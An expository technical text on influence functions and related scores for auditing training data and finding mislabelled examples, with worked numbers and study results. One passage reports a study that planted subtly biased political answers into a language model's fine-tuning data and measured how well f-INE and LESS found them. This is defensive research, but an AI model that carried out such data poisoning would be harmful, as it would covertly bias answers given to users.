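Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, show how the ideas of residual and leverage carry over to neural networks. They derive a general rule for how a model responds to changes in its data by treating training algorithms as approximate Bayesian inference. For a network with one output, removing example i changes the output for that example by about

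$$f_i(\theta_{-i}) - f_i(\theta) \approx v_i\, e_i, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{n}\psi_i^\top H^{-1}\psi_i$$

The prediction error eᵢ is the predicted probability minus the label for example i. The prediction variance vᵢ measures how loosely the training data determine the model's output for that example. An example has a large effect if eᵢ is far from zero and vᵢ is large.

In this notation, self-influence is vᵢeᵢ² and expected influence is vᵢp(1 − p). The error corresponds to the residual, and the variance corresponds to leverage. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) defines almost the same quantity as vᵢ for neural networks and calls it gradient leverage. It reports that a last-layer version correlates well with the full one in networks that have many more parameters than they need.

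Nickl and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining on three image datasets, using K-FAC for the curvature. The estimates ranked examples by effect in roughly the same order as retraining did. Most examples had very little effect, and the few with a large effect included images that looked mislabelled or ambiguous. An auditor would expect both kinds, because the score multiplies error by variance and either can make it high.

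Leverage is useful for measuring privacy risk. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) looks for the training examples most exposed to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular example was in the training set. The attacker exploits the difference in an example's loss between a model trained on it and one that wasn't. In linear regression with normally distributed inputs, the average difference is approximately proportional to the squared error times the leverage. People with unusual data are at more risk because their data has higher leverage, so a privacy score should include it. An auditor looking for wrong labels divides leverage out, because an unusual example can still be correctly labelled.

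### Expected gradient length

Active learning has long used a simpler version of expected influence. Expected gradient length scores an unlabelled example by the average length of the gradient it would produce, with the model's probabilities as weights:

$$\text{EGL}(x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\,\lVert g_k \rVert^2 = \text{tr}(F_x)$$

Apart from the factor 1/n, the expected squared length of the gradient is the expected influence with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in every direction. (The original version did not square the length.) The corresponding observed influence is the squared length of the gradient for the recorded label. Dividing one by the other gives a valid influence ratio without an inverse Hessian, but it describes a single gradient step rather than a move to a new optimum.

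Huang, Child and colleagues (2016), in *Active Learning for Speech Recognition*, used expected gradient length to choose recordings for transcription. They trained a network on 190 hours of transcribed speech and used it to rank recordings from another 1,700 hours. After adding the top 20% of the recordings, the network made 11% fewer word errors than after adding a random 20%, and about as many as after adding a random 40%. This is decent evidence that expected gradient length can predict how much a network would learn from an example before the label is available.

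Their ranking was also unrelated to one based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible labels, so expected influence measures more than uncertainty. Some recordings that ranked high on gradient length and low on entropy were short clips containing silence, background noise or filler words. Such clips would have a large denominator in an influence ratio, so a wrong transcription of one would stand out only if its observed influence were very large.

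A speech recogniser has too many possible transcriptions to sum over, so Huang and colleagues used only the 100 most likely. Leaving out unlikely labels makes the average too small, because those labels have the largest gradients. In the three-class example with equal weights, leaving out the label 4, which has a probability of only 1%, lowers the expected influence by 10%.

Some methods go further and use only the most likely label. *Influence Selection for Active Learning* (2021) estimates the influence of an unlabelled image from its expected gradient, and reports that using one label worked best. Xu and Kazantsev's result may explain why, since the average gradient over all the labels is zero. But the most likely label alone is a poor choice for the denominator of an influence ratio. In the three-class example, it would give an expected influence of 0.018 instead of 0.182, making every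 ratio ten times too large. Kirsch and Gal note that using the most likely label gives a biased estimate of the Fisher information, whereas a label drawn at random from the model's probabilities gives the right answer on average.

### Text

For a language model, an example is often a prompt with an answer. The possible labels are all the answers that the model might have given, and an auditor has to sample them:

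1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the recorded answer and its self-influence.
2. Sample several other answers to the same prompt from the model, without any setting that favours likely words.
3. Compute the self-influence of each sampled answer and average them.
4. Divide the first number by the average.

With 20 samples, the method needs 21 gradients and 21 products with the inverse Hessian for each example, whereas self-influence needs one of each.

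Small samples also distort the estimated ratio. If the model gives the recorded answer a probability of 0.999, there is a 98% chance that all 20 samples will be identical to it. The estimated ratio is then exactly 1, whereas the true ratio is likely to be close to zero. Likewise, if a rare answer has a very large influence, most sets of samples will miss it and the estimated ratio will be too high.

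Answer length also affects self-influence. The gradient for an answer is the sum of the gradients for its tokens. If those are about equally large and unrelated to one another, self-influence grows in proportion to length. A 200-token answer to a prompt that the model usually answers in 20 tokens would then have a ratio of about 10, even if it is correct and just more thorough.

The auditor can avoid this by sampling one token at a time. At each position, the model sees the recorded answer up to that point and gives probabilities for the next token. The auditor draws a replacement token from those probabilities, but the next position again uses the recorded text. The expected influence of the whole answer is the sum over positions:

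$$\text{expected influence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \text{tr}\big(H^{-1} F_t\big)$$

F_t is the Fisher information at position t. Products of gradients from different positions average to zero because each gradient has mean zero given the text before it. The recorded and sampled answers now have the same length.

One bad token may have little effect on the ratio of observed to expected influence for a long answer. Suppose each of 100 tokens has an expected influence of 0.2, and the observed influence is 0.2 for 99 of them and 1.8 for the other. If the products between positions are negligible, the ratio for the whole answer is only 1.08, although the bad token's own ratio is 9. An answer with one wrong number or name would look normal unless the auditor also computed the ratio for each token.

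Text without a prompt needs the token-by-token version, because sampling whole documents gives every document the same denominator. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) uses a related measure, the score statistic gᵀF⁻¹g, to detect inputs unlike a model's training data. Here F is the Fisher information of the whole model. In theory, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the model has parameters, so its average is the number of parameters. Dividing by that average would leave the ranking unchanged.

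### Predictions from a model that has not memorised the example

An example's expected influence is supposed to be computed from the rest of the data. If the network has trained on the example and memorised its label, q is close to 1 and the ratio is close to 0, whether the label is right or wrong.

Nickl and colleagues correct for this without retraining. They add vᵢeᵢ to the network's output to estimate what the output would have been if the network had been trained without example i. The sum of the resulting losses over the training set predicted the test loss almost perfectly as they varied the strength of the regularisation. But with networks trained by ordinary gradient descent, the estimates got worse when the network overfitted.

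The correction fails for memorised labels because it is too small. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, the example's own contribution to the curvature limits vᵢ to at most 1/(q(1 − q)). The error has size 1 − q, so the correction to the log-odds is at most 1/q. If q is 0.999, the correction can lower the log-odds from 6.9 to no lower than 5.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.997. The ratio therefore rises from 0.001 to at most 0.003. A network that had never seen the example might have given its label a probability of 0.01, for a ratio of 99.

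Dorseuil and colleagues also use a Newton step on the loss of the other examples. This step avoids the limit because it leaves out the example's own curvature, but it still extrapolates from a network that has memorised the label. It is safer to use a model that never learned the label, and there are several ways to get one.

- Held-out folds. Split the data into five parts, say, and train five networks, each on four of them. Each network then scores the part it has not seen. This takes five trainings instead of one for every example. The formulas now describe adding the example instead of removing it, which is how Xu and Kazantsev use influence functions. If copies of a bad example are spread over all the parts, however, every network will have learned from some of them.
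- Early checkpoints. A copy of the network from early in training may not have memorised the wrong labels yet, and it costs nothing extra if the developer saved it. It may not have learned the rare but correct examples either. If training goes through the data only once, as it often does for language models, any checkpoint from before the example's turn has not seen it at all.
- A smaller model. A network with fewer parameters has less room to memorise individual examples. It is usually less accurate too, so more of the correct labels will surprise it.

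The gradients and the Hessian should come from the same model as the probabilities. Dividing a memorising network's self-influence by a held-out network's expected influence would make almost every ratio close to zero.

Even with these precautions, the correctly labelled seven with a bar through its stem would get a high ratio from a network trained on no others like it.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the labels it gives a probability of 0.01 occur 1% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The ratio averages 1 only if the model is calibrated. Suppose an overconfident two-class model gives a probability of 0.001 to labels that actually occur 1% of the time. The ratio for those labels is 999, and the average for such inputs is about 10. If the model is underconfident and gives those labels a probability of 0.05, their ratio is 19 and the average is 0.24.

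The average ratio over the dataset is a poor test of calibration because a few extreme values can dominate it. A single label with a predicted probability of one in a million raises the average over 10,000 examples by 100. A more reliable test is to group examples by predicted probability and count how often each label occurs, ideally using examples whose labels someone has checked.

With two classes, some miscalibration does not affect the ranking. If the model's log-odds are all too extreme by the same factor, the ratios change but their order does not, so an auditor working down the list still checks the same examples in the same order. With more classes, even a uniform exaggeration can reorder the examples. Miscalibration that affects one group more than others is worse, regardless of the number of classes. If a model is overconfident about handwriting from one country, many correct labels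 from that country will appear near the top of the list.

Unusual inputs are especially likely to cause this problem, because a single trained network's probabilities leave out the uncertainty about its parameters. Kirsch and Gal warn that this shortcut is probably a bad approximation in the cases that matter for active learning. In the earlier straight-line example, the point at (25, 22) had a ratio of 0.7, but using the noise variance alone, as if the line were known exactly, gives 7.9. Averaging the probabilities of several separately trained networks restores some of the missing uncertainty.

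Errors in the training labels also affect a calibrated model's predictions. If annotators mislabelled 10% of the sevens as ones at random, a model calibrated to the recorded labels should give a clear seven a 10% probability of being labelled 1. Each of those mistakes then has a ratio of only 9 in a two-class problem. If they had mislabelled 0.1% of the sevens this way, the ratio would be 999. Common mistakes are therefore harder to find with the ratio than rare ones, even when the model's predictions are as good as the data allow.

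## Other scales for an influence score

Removing an example might raise the loss on a query by 0.02. Whether that is a large change depends on the query, the network and the size of the dataset, so a raw influence score means little on its own. The influence ratio compares the score with its average over the labels that the example might have had. Other researchers have compared it with the example's effect on the whole model, with simulated data, or with the randomness of training. Different examples rank highest under each comparison.

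### Effect on the whole model

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) aims to explain a model's predictions by showing users the training examples that influenced them. Plain influence functions kept returning the same few outliers and mislabelled examples, which affect many predictions, so *RelatIF* looks for the example that most changes the prediction for one query for a given amount of change to the whole model.

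Suppose that the weight of example i changes by ε. To first order, the loss on the query q changes by ε g_qᵀH⁻¹g_i and the parameters move a distance of ε‖H⁻¹g_i‖. If they may move no further than δ, the largest possible ε is δ/‖H⁻¹g_i‖. The best example is then the one with the largest value, ignoring sign, of

$$\theta\text{-relative influence} = \frac{g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i}{\lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert}$$

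A second version limits the expected squared change in the loss, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. It gives

$$\ell\text{-relative influence} = \frac{g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i}}$$

The expression under the root is n times the example's self-influence. Both formulas discard the size of the example's effect and keep only its direction. (Scaling every gradient to unit length does something similar without a Hessian.)

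For an auditor looking for wrong labels, ℓ-relative influence works in the opposite direction from the influence ratio. With two classes, the gradient is (p − y)ψ, and the label affects it through the factor p − y. This factor cancels from the ℓ-relative influence except for its sign, leaving a score that depends on the inputs, whereas in the influence ratio the inputs cancel.

Suppose image A has ψᵀH⁻¹ψ = 4 and g_qᵀH⁻¹ψ = 1. Image B is more closely related to the query, with values of 4 and 1.8. The table ignores signs and holds the model fixed:

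| Training image | Probability of recorded label | Plain influence | ℓ-relative influence | Influence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong label | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 99 |
| A, right label | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| B, right label | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

Image A's ℓ-relative influence changes only in sign when its label changes, and A ranks below B with either label. The influence ratio ranks the mislabelled image far above both correctly labelled ones.

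With more classes, the label also affects the gradient's direction, so the cancellation is incomplete, but the effect is still strong. Barshan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits and found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. The model gave the labels of the selected images an average probability of 0.168 when they were selected by plain influence and 0.938 when they were selected by ℓ-relative influence. The number of different images selected rose from 2,704 to 8,776.

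For each of 100 test images, they then retrained the model without the top-ranked training image. Removing the images chosen by ℓ-relative influence raised the loss on the test image by 0.0086 on average, compared with 0.0106 for those chosen by plain influence. Their effect on the losses of the whole training set was about a thirteenth as large as that of the images chosen by plain influence.

RelatIF is therefore a poor screen for wrong labels, and Barshan and colleagues acknowledge that someone debugging a model may prefer to see the high-loss examples. RelatIF could be more useful for tracing one bad answer to its source. Plain influence may rank a well-learned poisoned example low because its gradient is small, even if the gradient's direction closely matches that of the query's gradient.

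### Cook's distance in simulated data

Cook's distance is hard to compare between groups of different sizes. Deleting more data tends to move the fit further, so a large group can look influential when nothing is wrong with it. Zhu, Ibrahim and Cho (2012), in *Perturbation and Scaled Cook's Distance*, proposed comparing the distance D for a group with its distribution under the fitted model:

$$\text{scaled Cook's distance} = \frac{D - \mathbb{E}[D]}{\text{SD}[D]}$$

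To estimate the mean and standard deviation of D, the analyst generates about 100 datasets from the fitted model, usually keeping the inputs as they are, and computes D for the same group in each. A first-order approximation avoids refitting the model for every dataset.

This is close to the influence ratio. Dividing the top and bottom by E[D] gives

$$\text{scaled Cook's distance} = \frac{R - 1}{\text{SD}[R]}, \qquad R = \frac{D}{\mathbb{E}[D]}$$

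For a single observation in a linear regression with known noise variance, R exactly equals the influence ratio. The mean of D is h/(1 − h), where h is the leverage, and its standard deviation is √2 times that. The scaled distance is therefore (t² − 1)/√2, where t is the residual divided by its standard error. Because leverage cancels, the scaled distance and R rank observations identically.

The ratio R and the scaled distance can rank groups differently, because only the scaled distance corrects for spread. If the estimate can move equally in p independent directions, R has a standard deviation of √(2/p). A ratio of 3 then becomes a scaled distance of 1.4 when p is 1 and 4.5 when p is 10, which reflects how much rarer that ratio is when p is 10. The correction is only partial, because a scaled distance of 4.5 or more has a probability of 0.007 when p is 1 and 0.0009 when p is 10. Zhu and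 colleagues also report the share of simulated scores that fall below the observed one, which is easier to compare across groups.

They reject a simpler correction, which would divide D by the "degree of perturbation", a measure of how much information the group provides about the model's parameters. For one observation, the degree of perturbation is about h/2 and D is t²h/(1 − h), so dividing leaves about 2t²/(1 − h), which still increases with the leverage h. The influence ratio avoids this because it divides by the expected distance.

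The main weakness of the scaled distance is that the simulated data come from a model fitted to all the data, including the group under test, whereas expected influence uses only the rest of the data. In the earlier straight-line example, including the point at (25, 10) in the noise estimate would lower its scaled distance from 17 to 3.7.

Zhu and colleagues tested their scaled Cook's distance on the weights of 298 infants, each measured between 2 and 30 times. Child 269 had the largest Cook's distance but only a moderate scaled distance. Most of the difference probably came from leverage, since this child's visits were at older ages than the other children's. Child 246 had an unremarkable Cook's distance of 0.253 but a scaled distance of 21.4, higher than any simulated score.

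That result depended on the model. The first model assumed that weights vary equally at every age, but the residuals spread out as the children grew. When the researchers let the variance change with age, far fewer children looked influential, and child 246 dropped out of the top five. Only one child was in the top five under both models. An auditor who finds many high scores should therefore consider whether the model is wrong before deleting data.

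Searching for the most influential group creates another problem, because the largest of many scores will be large even in clean data. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) derive the distribution of this maximum for linear regression. They set the suspect group aside, split the remaining data into blocks and find the most influential group in each. They then fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima to estimate the probability of a group at least as influential as the suspect one.

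A group of records can change a study's conclusion without being abnormal. In data on 20,800 law students, removing 77 records changed a coefficient from −0.041 to 0.112, reversing its sign, but this change was within the expected range under the test. Removing another set of 17 records moved the coefficient only from −0.041 to −0.022, but that was more than expected for so small a set (p = 0.019).

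The test also flagged a likely recording error among 1,295 sparrows. Removing one bird raised the slope between head and leg length from 0.011 to 0.219, with a p-value below 0.001. Konrad and Kuschnig suggest that somebody may have swapped the bird's two measurements, because they would look normal the other way round.

### The randomness of training

In a neural network, an example's score can also change from one training run to the next. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) swapped two MNIST images of the same class in the training order and left the rest of the order unchanged. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK gave one of the images a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

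*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) found similar instability in reinforcement learning, where a language model learns from answers it generated itself. It compared two scores, one based on the size of an answer's gradient and the other on its direction, in three runs with identical settings. Only the size score did better than chance in the first run, only the direction score in the second, and both in the third. When the second run's checkpoint generated a fresh set of answers, the direction score's AUC, the probability of ranking a relevant answer above an irrelevant one, fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The strength of the behaviour being traced also varied widely between runs, so some of the instability was in the models themselves.

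Panda and colleagues treat influence as a hypothesis test. Suppose we train many networks on all the data and many others without example z, then record each network's loss on a query. The test is to guess from one of these losses whether z was in the training set. If the two distributions of losses overlap almost completely, the guess is little better than chance, and removing z makes no noticeable difference in a single run.

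The test can go wrong in two ways. Let α be the probability of concluding that z was absent when it was present, and β the probability of the opposite mistake. If both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and their means differ by μ, then

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. This μ is the influence score, and its sign gives the direction of the effect. With α set at 5%, the test misses the removal of z 74% of the time if μ is 1, but only 9% of the time if μ is 3.

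A single number generally cannot summarise two distributions. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effects are equal, but the first example matters more to someone who will train once, and the second to someone who will train many times and keep the best network. Panda and colleagues argue that μ is enough for neural networks because training combines many small, similar steps. The trade-off between α and β then approaches the one for two normal distributions, by a version of the central limit theorem.

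Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of trainings for each example. The f-INE algorithm instead collects its data during training:

1. Train the network on all the data and pause after each epoch (a full pass through the data).
2. Draw a random batch of other examples, add z, and average the dot products between their gradients and the query's gradient.
3. Do the same for a random batch without z.
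4. Subtract the corresponding values from a second network, trained alongside the first, to remove trends that both share.
5. After training, try many thresholds for telling the two lists of numbers apart. Compute μ from the error rates at each threshold and keep the value furthest from zero.

Panda and colleagues describe this as a single training run, although step 4 adds a second network. More importantly, the numbers come from different moments in the same run, and the network has trained on z throughout, so the second list does not show how a network trained without z would behave. The algorithm measures whether z's gradient stands out from those of other examples, which may not predict what would happen across separate runs.

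Their main test used the language model Llama-3.1-8B and LIMA, a collection of about a thousand instructions with example answers. They added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion, then fine-tuned the model. On two-choice questions, negative responses rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, compared with a model trained on clean data.

For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned instructions, averaged over three runs, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. An auditor would have to read about 220 examples to find 30 of the 50 poisoned ones, and the other 20 would remain in the data.

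LESS averages the gradient similarities over training, so it can miss an example with an occasional large effect. One poisoned instruction asked for a story about Biden's childhood, and the answer ended by mildly suggesting that his talk of unity was nostalgia. This example scored 2.64 with f-INE, which put it in the top 10%, but only 0.04 with LESS. Its two lists of similarities had nearly the same mean, but only one had a long tail. Two normal distributions with equal spread would not differ in this way, so f-INE succeeded here because the data did not fit the model behind μ.

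Scores also varied less between runs with f-INE than with LESS. For each example, the researchers divided the standard deviation of its three scores by the absolute value of their mean. The average of this ratio over the whole dataset was 64% lower for f-INE. Some of the difference may come from the last step of f-INE's algorithm, which keeps the value furthest from zero. This makes means near zero less likely, and dividing by such a mean can make the ratio very large. On MNIST with 20% of the labels changed at random, f-INE found almost exactly as many wrong labels as TracIn.

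### Averaging over labels and over runs

The influence ratio and μ rely on different averages. Expected influence averages over the labels that an example might have had, with the rest of the data fixed. The hypothesis test averages over training runs, with every label fixed. Let Δ be the average change in a query's loss when the example is removed, and Δ_k what that change would have been with label k. If the loss is normally distributed across runs, then

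$$R = \frac{\Delta^2}{\sum_k p(k \mid x)\,\Delta_k^2} \qquad\qquad \mu^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{\text{variance of the loss across runs}}$$

Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs. Removing a mislabelled example changes the loss by 0.02 on average, while the typical change over the possible labels is 0.004. The ratio of their squares is 25, so the label is suspicious, but μ is only 0.2. It would take about 200 trainings with the example and 200 without it for the change to reach two standard errors. For an unusual but correctly labelled example, the actual and typical changes might both be 0.3. Then μ is 3 and the ratio is 1, so the example affects the loss substantially but its label isn't suspicious.

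An audit may need both numbers, one to decide whether the label looks wrong and the other to decide whether correcting it would make a noticeable difference. Even an auditor who only wants the ratio must deal with randomness between runs. If the auditor measures each change by comparing one run with the example and one without, noise adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to the average squared change in both the numerator and the denominator. The ratio for the mislabelled example is then 0.0204/0.020016, or about 1.02, instead of 25. Averaging each change over 100 pairs of runs before squaring raises the ratio only to about 2.8.

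In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) describe an approach that needs less computation. They train several networks on all the data and use influence functions to estimate how each would change without the example. Because each network is compared with an estimated version of itself, most of the noise between runs cancels. They also argue that noise explains much of the poor agreement between influence estimates and leave-one-out refits.

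An auditor could use the same set of networks for both halves of the ratio, averaging each label's estimated effect over the networks before squaring it. This would still miss examples that mainly affect how much the runs differ. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs.

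## Finding mislabelled examples

Researchers usually test a screen for wrong labels by changing some labels in a clean dataset, training a network on the result, and checking how many of the changed examples the screen ranks near the top. Influence scores often do well in these tests, but the results depend on the kind of label error and on which behaviour the score is meant to explain.

### Why a wrong label stands out

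Suppose that 1% of the sevens in a large collection of digits are labelled 1. A network that has memorised none of these mislabelled sevens gives a clear seven a probability of about 0.01 of being labelled 1. The wrong label then has a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.01 for the right one. A mislabelled example usually has high self-influence too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that no other example helps lower the loss on an example that is one of a kind, so removing it from the training data would raise its loss.

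Memorisation can hide this. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) gives the usual measure of how far a network has memorised example i:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

A memorised wrong label scores close to 1, because the network predicts it only after training on it. But an auditor with a single trained network can measure only the first term, and once the network has memorised the example, the example's loss and self-influence are close to zero. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) instead proposes comparing the example's loss under two models, one of which has had extra training on the examples being tested. On a subset of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, this method found wrong labels better and faster than influence functions did.

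Another approach is to stop the network from memorising wrong labels. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) proposes two loss functions for this purpose, and they improved detection in nearly all of its experiments. They may also prevent the network from learning some correct labels that are difficult to learn.

Self-influence can find mislabelled examples even where it poorly estimates the effect of retraining, because a screen only needs wrong labels to score higher than right ones. Bae and colleagues found almost no agreement between influence estimates and retraining from scratch, but they still found corrupted MNIST labels much faster with self-influence than by inspecting images at random.

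Errors that follow a pattern are harder to find than scattered ones. The next table shows the losses for clear sevens if the network has learned how often each label occurs but has memorised no individual image:

| Labels of the sevens | Loss of a wrong label | Loss of a right label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong, spread evenly over nine digits | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 20% wrong, all labelled 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
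| 60% wrong, all labelled 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When mislabelled examples are all wrong in the same way, each one makes the others look correct. Once they outnumber the correctly labelled examples, the correct labels look like the errors.

### Four influence signals

Myrtakis and colleagues compared four ways of turning TracIn scores into a ranking. Self-influence uses the example's influence on itself, and the other three use its influence on validation examples, which the researchers assume have correct labels:

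- Marginal influence adds up the influence on all the validation examples.
- Average absolute influence ignores the signs before averaging.
- GD-class adds up the influence on each class separately and takes the lowest total.

The researchers took a 10% sample of each of three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and three tabular ones. For the images, they fine-tuned networks on the corrupted samples after pretraining on other data or, in one case, on CIFAR-10 itself. They trained the tabular networks from scratch.

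Self-influence was the best signal for uniform noise, where a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class. It worked well when more than about 10% of the labels were wrong and got worse below that. Marginal influence was the worst signal, because positive and negative effects cancel. An example that raises one validation loss by 3 and lowers another by 3 has a marginal influence of 0, the same as an example that changes neither loss.

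Self-influence did substantially worse on class-dependent noise, where the researchers changed labels in one class to one other class, especially in networks trained from scratch. This may be partly because the errors supported one another, but F1 would have fallen anyway because there were fewer errors to find. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong labels follow two normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart. If 10% of the labels are wrong, flagging the most suspect 10% of examples gives an F1 of 0.61. If 1% are wrong, as when 10% of the labels in one of ten equal-sized classes are changed, flagging the most suspect 1% gives an F1 of 0.32, although the score separates the two groups equally well. The same effect probably explains part of the decline at low rates of uniform noise.

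No signal reliably found anomalous inputs. The researchers added images from Fashion-MNIST to MNIST under one of the existing digit labels, and the network learned to classify them with 100% accuracy. When many similar images share a label, each has little influence because the network can learn the label from the others. The signals also missed digits damaged by brightness changes or stripes. The network can easily predict the label of some badly damaged images, so they have leverage but almost no residual.

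Unlike F1, the AUC doesn't depend on how many labels are wrong, so it is easier to compare across datasets. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, corrupted 10% of the labels in a sample of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and ranked the images by self-influence. With a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, the AUC was 0.54 for TracIn and 0.60 for TRAK, where 0.5 is chance. With ViT-B/16, a larger network of a different design, the AUCs were 0.71 and 0.80 respectively. Learning a separate weight for each group of parameters, without using information about which labels were wrong, raised the AUCs to 0.61 and 0.68 for the ResNet and to about 0.84 and 0.83 for the ViT.

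These results are much weaker than the usual ones on MNIST. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a sample of 50,000 has only about fifty photographs of each, and many correctly labelled images will have no close match. The choice of estimator seems to matter less on easier data. *Integrated Influence* (2025) flipped 10% of the labels in samples of 1,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all the attribution methods tested had similar AUCs. In the MNIST test by Panda and colleagues, f-INE only matched TracIn, while influence functions were about 4% behind f-INE and TRAK about 14% behind.

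### Influence on trusted examples

An auditor who has a trusted set of examples with verified labels can estimate which training examples make the network worse at classifying that set. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of them with random wrong labels, and used another 5,000 correctly labelled images as the trusted set. They ranked the training images by their estimates of how much each one worsened the network's classification of the trusted images.

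They measured that harm in three ways: by the loss on the trusted images, by the logit of the right class, and by its hard margin. GradSim in the table is the plain product of gradients in the final network. The figures are AUPRC, averaged over three training runs, and a random ranking scored 0.198:

| Estimator | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
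| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

Changing the behaviour from loss to logit almost doubled TracIn's score but lowered LiSSA's. TracIn may have gained because the gradient of the logit doesn't vanish on trusted images that the network already classifies confidently. The gradient of the loss almost vanishes on these images, so most of the trusted set contributes very little when the behaviour is the loss. This can't fully explain the results, because LiSSA would then have gained too.

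Two methods that only measure the similarity between training and trusted images scored 0.216 and 0.197, barely better than chance at best. This is expected, because a mislabelled picture of a cat looks as much like other cats as a correctly labelled one does.

The top of a ranking can be good even when the rest is poor. With the loss as the behaviour, TracIn had an AUC of 0.50 over the whole list, yet 81% of the images in its top 1% were mislabelled. With the logit as the behaviour, 99.5% of the images in GradSim's top 1% were mislabelled, but only 39% of those in its top 10%, so it would not suit an auditor who wanted to check many images.

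TracIn with the logit stayed the most accurate further down the ranking. Of the 4,500 images in its top 10%, 83% were mislabelled, so an auditor who checked them all would have found about 3,700 of the 9,000 wrong labels. When Li and colleagues deleted these images and retrained, test accuracy rose by 3.20 percentage points, even though about 760 of them were correctly labelled. Deleting the top 10% ranked by TracIn with the loss raised accuracy by 1.06 points, and deleting a random 10% lowered it by 1.67.

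The smaller differences in accuracy are hard to trust. Deleting only the top 1% lowered accuracy for every method, and deleting a random 1% lowered it by 2.58 points, more than deleting a random 10% did. Losing 450 images out of 45,000 should hardly matter, so something about the retraining probably moved accuracy by a point or two. The gap of almost five points between TracIn with the logit and random deletion is too large to dismiss for that reason.

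TracIn with the logit was also the most consistent. It scored between 0.602 and 0.801 on four network designs, while LiSSA's best score was only 0.307 on one design and 0.237 on another. As the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 40%, TracIn's AUPRC with the logit rose from 0.329 to 0.800. The AUPRC of a random ranking also rose, from 0.050 to 0.395, so TracIn went from 6.6 times chance to twice chance.

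Human annotators' errors are harder to detect than random label flips. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) includes tests on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 labelled by people. Its method, which estimates influence at a flat minimum of the validation loss, beat LiSSA, TracIn and two other estimators in all but one comparison.

Trusted examples can also help with labelling errors that all go in the same direction. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, kept only the fours and nines in MNIST and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. They trained a small network on these images and averaged each training image's influence across the test images that the network misclassified. At one threshold, they caught almost 90% of the wrong labels (about 1,070 of 1,190) and flagged 0.40% of the right ones (about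 40).

The choice of queries probably helped, because a network trained on nines labelled as fours tends to mistake nines for fours, and the training images that push it towards that mistake are largely the mislabelled ones. But the auditor needs correct test labels to know which predictions are mistakes, and would have to choose the threshold without knowing which training labels had been flipped.

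The method did much worse on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues relabelled 20% of the X-rays marked as showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as showing none. Flipped images still tended to have higher scores, but so did many unflipped ones. For one misclassified test image, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. This is weak evidence, because if 20% of all the training labels had been wrong, a random ten would include three or more of them about a third of the time. The true share was lower, since only positive labels were flipped, but even at 10% the probability would be 7%. Some of the other harmful images had odd patterns or artefacts. The researchers suggest that the network may not have learned the X-rays well, and that using only its last layer for the Hessian may have made the scores less reliable.

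### Wrong answers and wrong explanations

An example in a language model's training data can be only partly wrong. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on 5,000 school science questions from the ScienceQA dataset. Each training response was an explanation followed by an answer. In 500 of them, they changed the answer but left the explanation alone, so that one response explained why a car key is about 2 inches long and then chose 2 feet. In another 500, they kept the right answer but swapped in an explanation from a different question, so that one response about which word is unlike the others explained that water is wet.

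Scores based on the answer's logit or margin detected wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the estimator. Scores based on the loss on the explanation had an AUPRC of 0.11 to 0.13, where chance is about 0.10. For wrong explanations, the explanation-based scores did better. GradSim, for example, scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The pattern was the same in two other language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

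Ranking examples by the loss on the whole response, the obvious default, was better at finding wrong explanations than wrong answers. The answer is a single letter at the end of a long response, so its loss has little effect on the average over all the tokens. An auditor has to decide in advance what kind of mistake to look for, or run a separate ranking for each.

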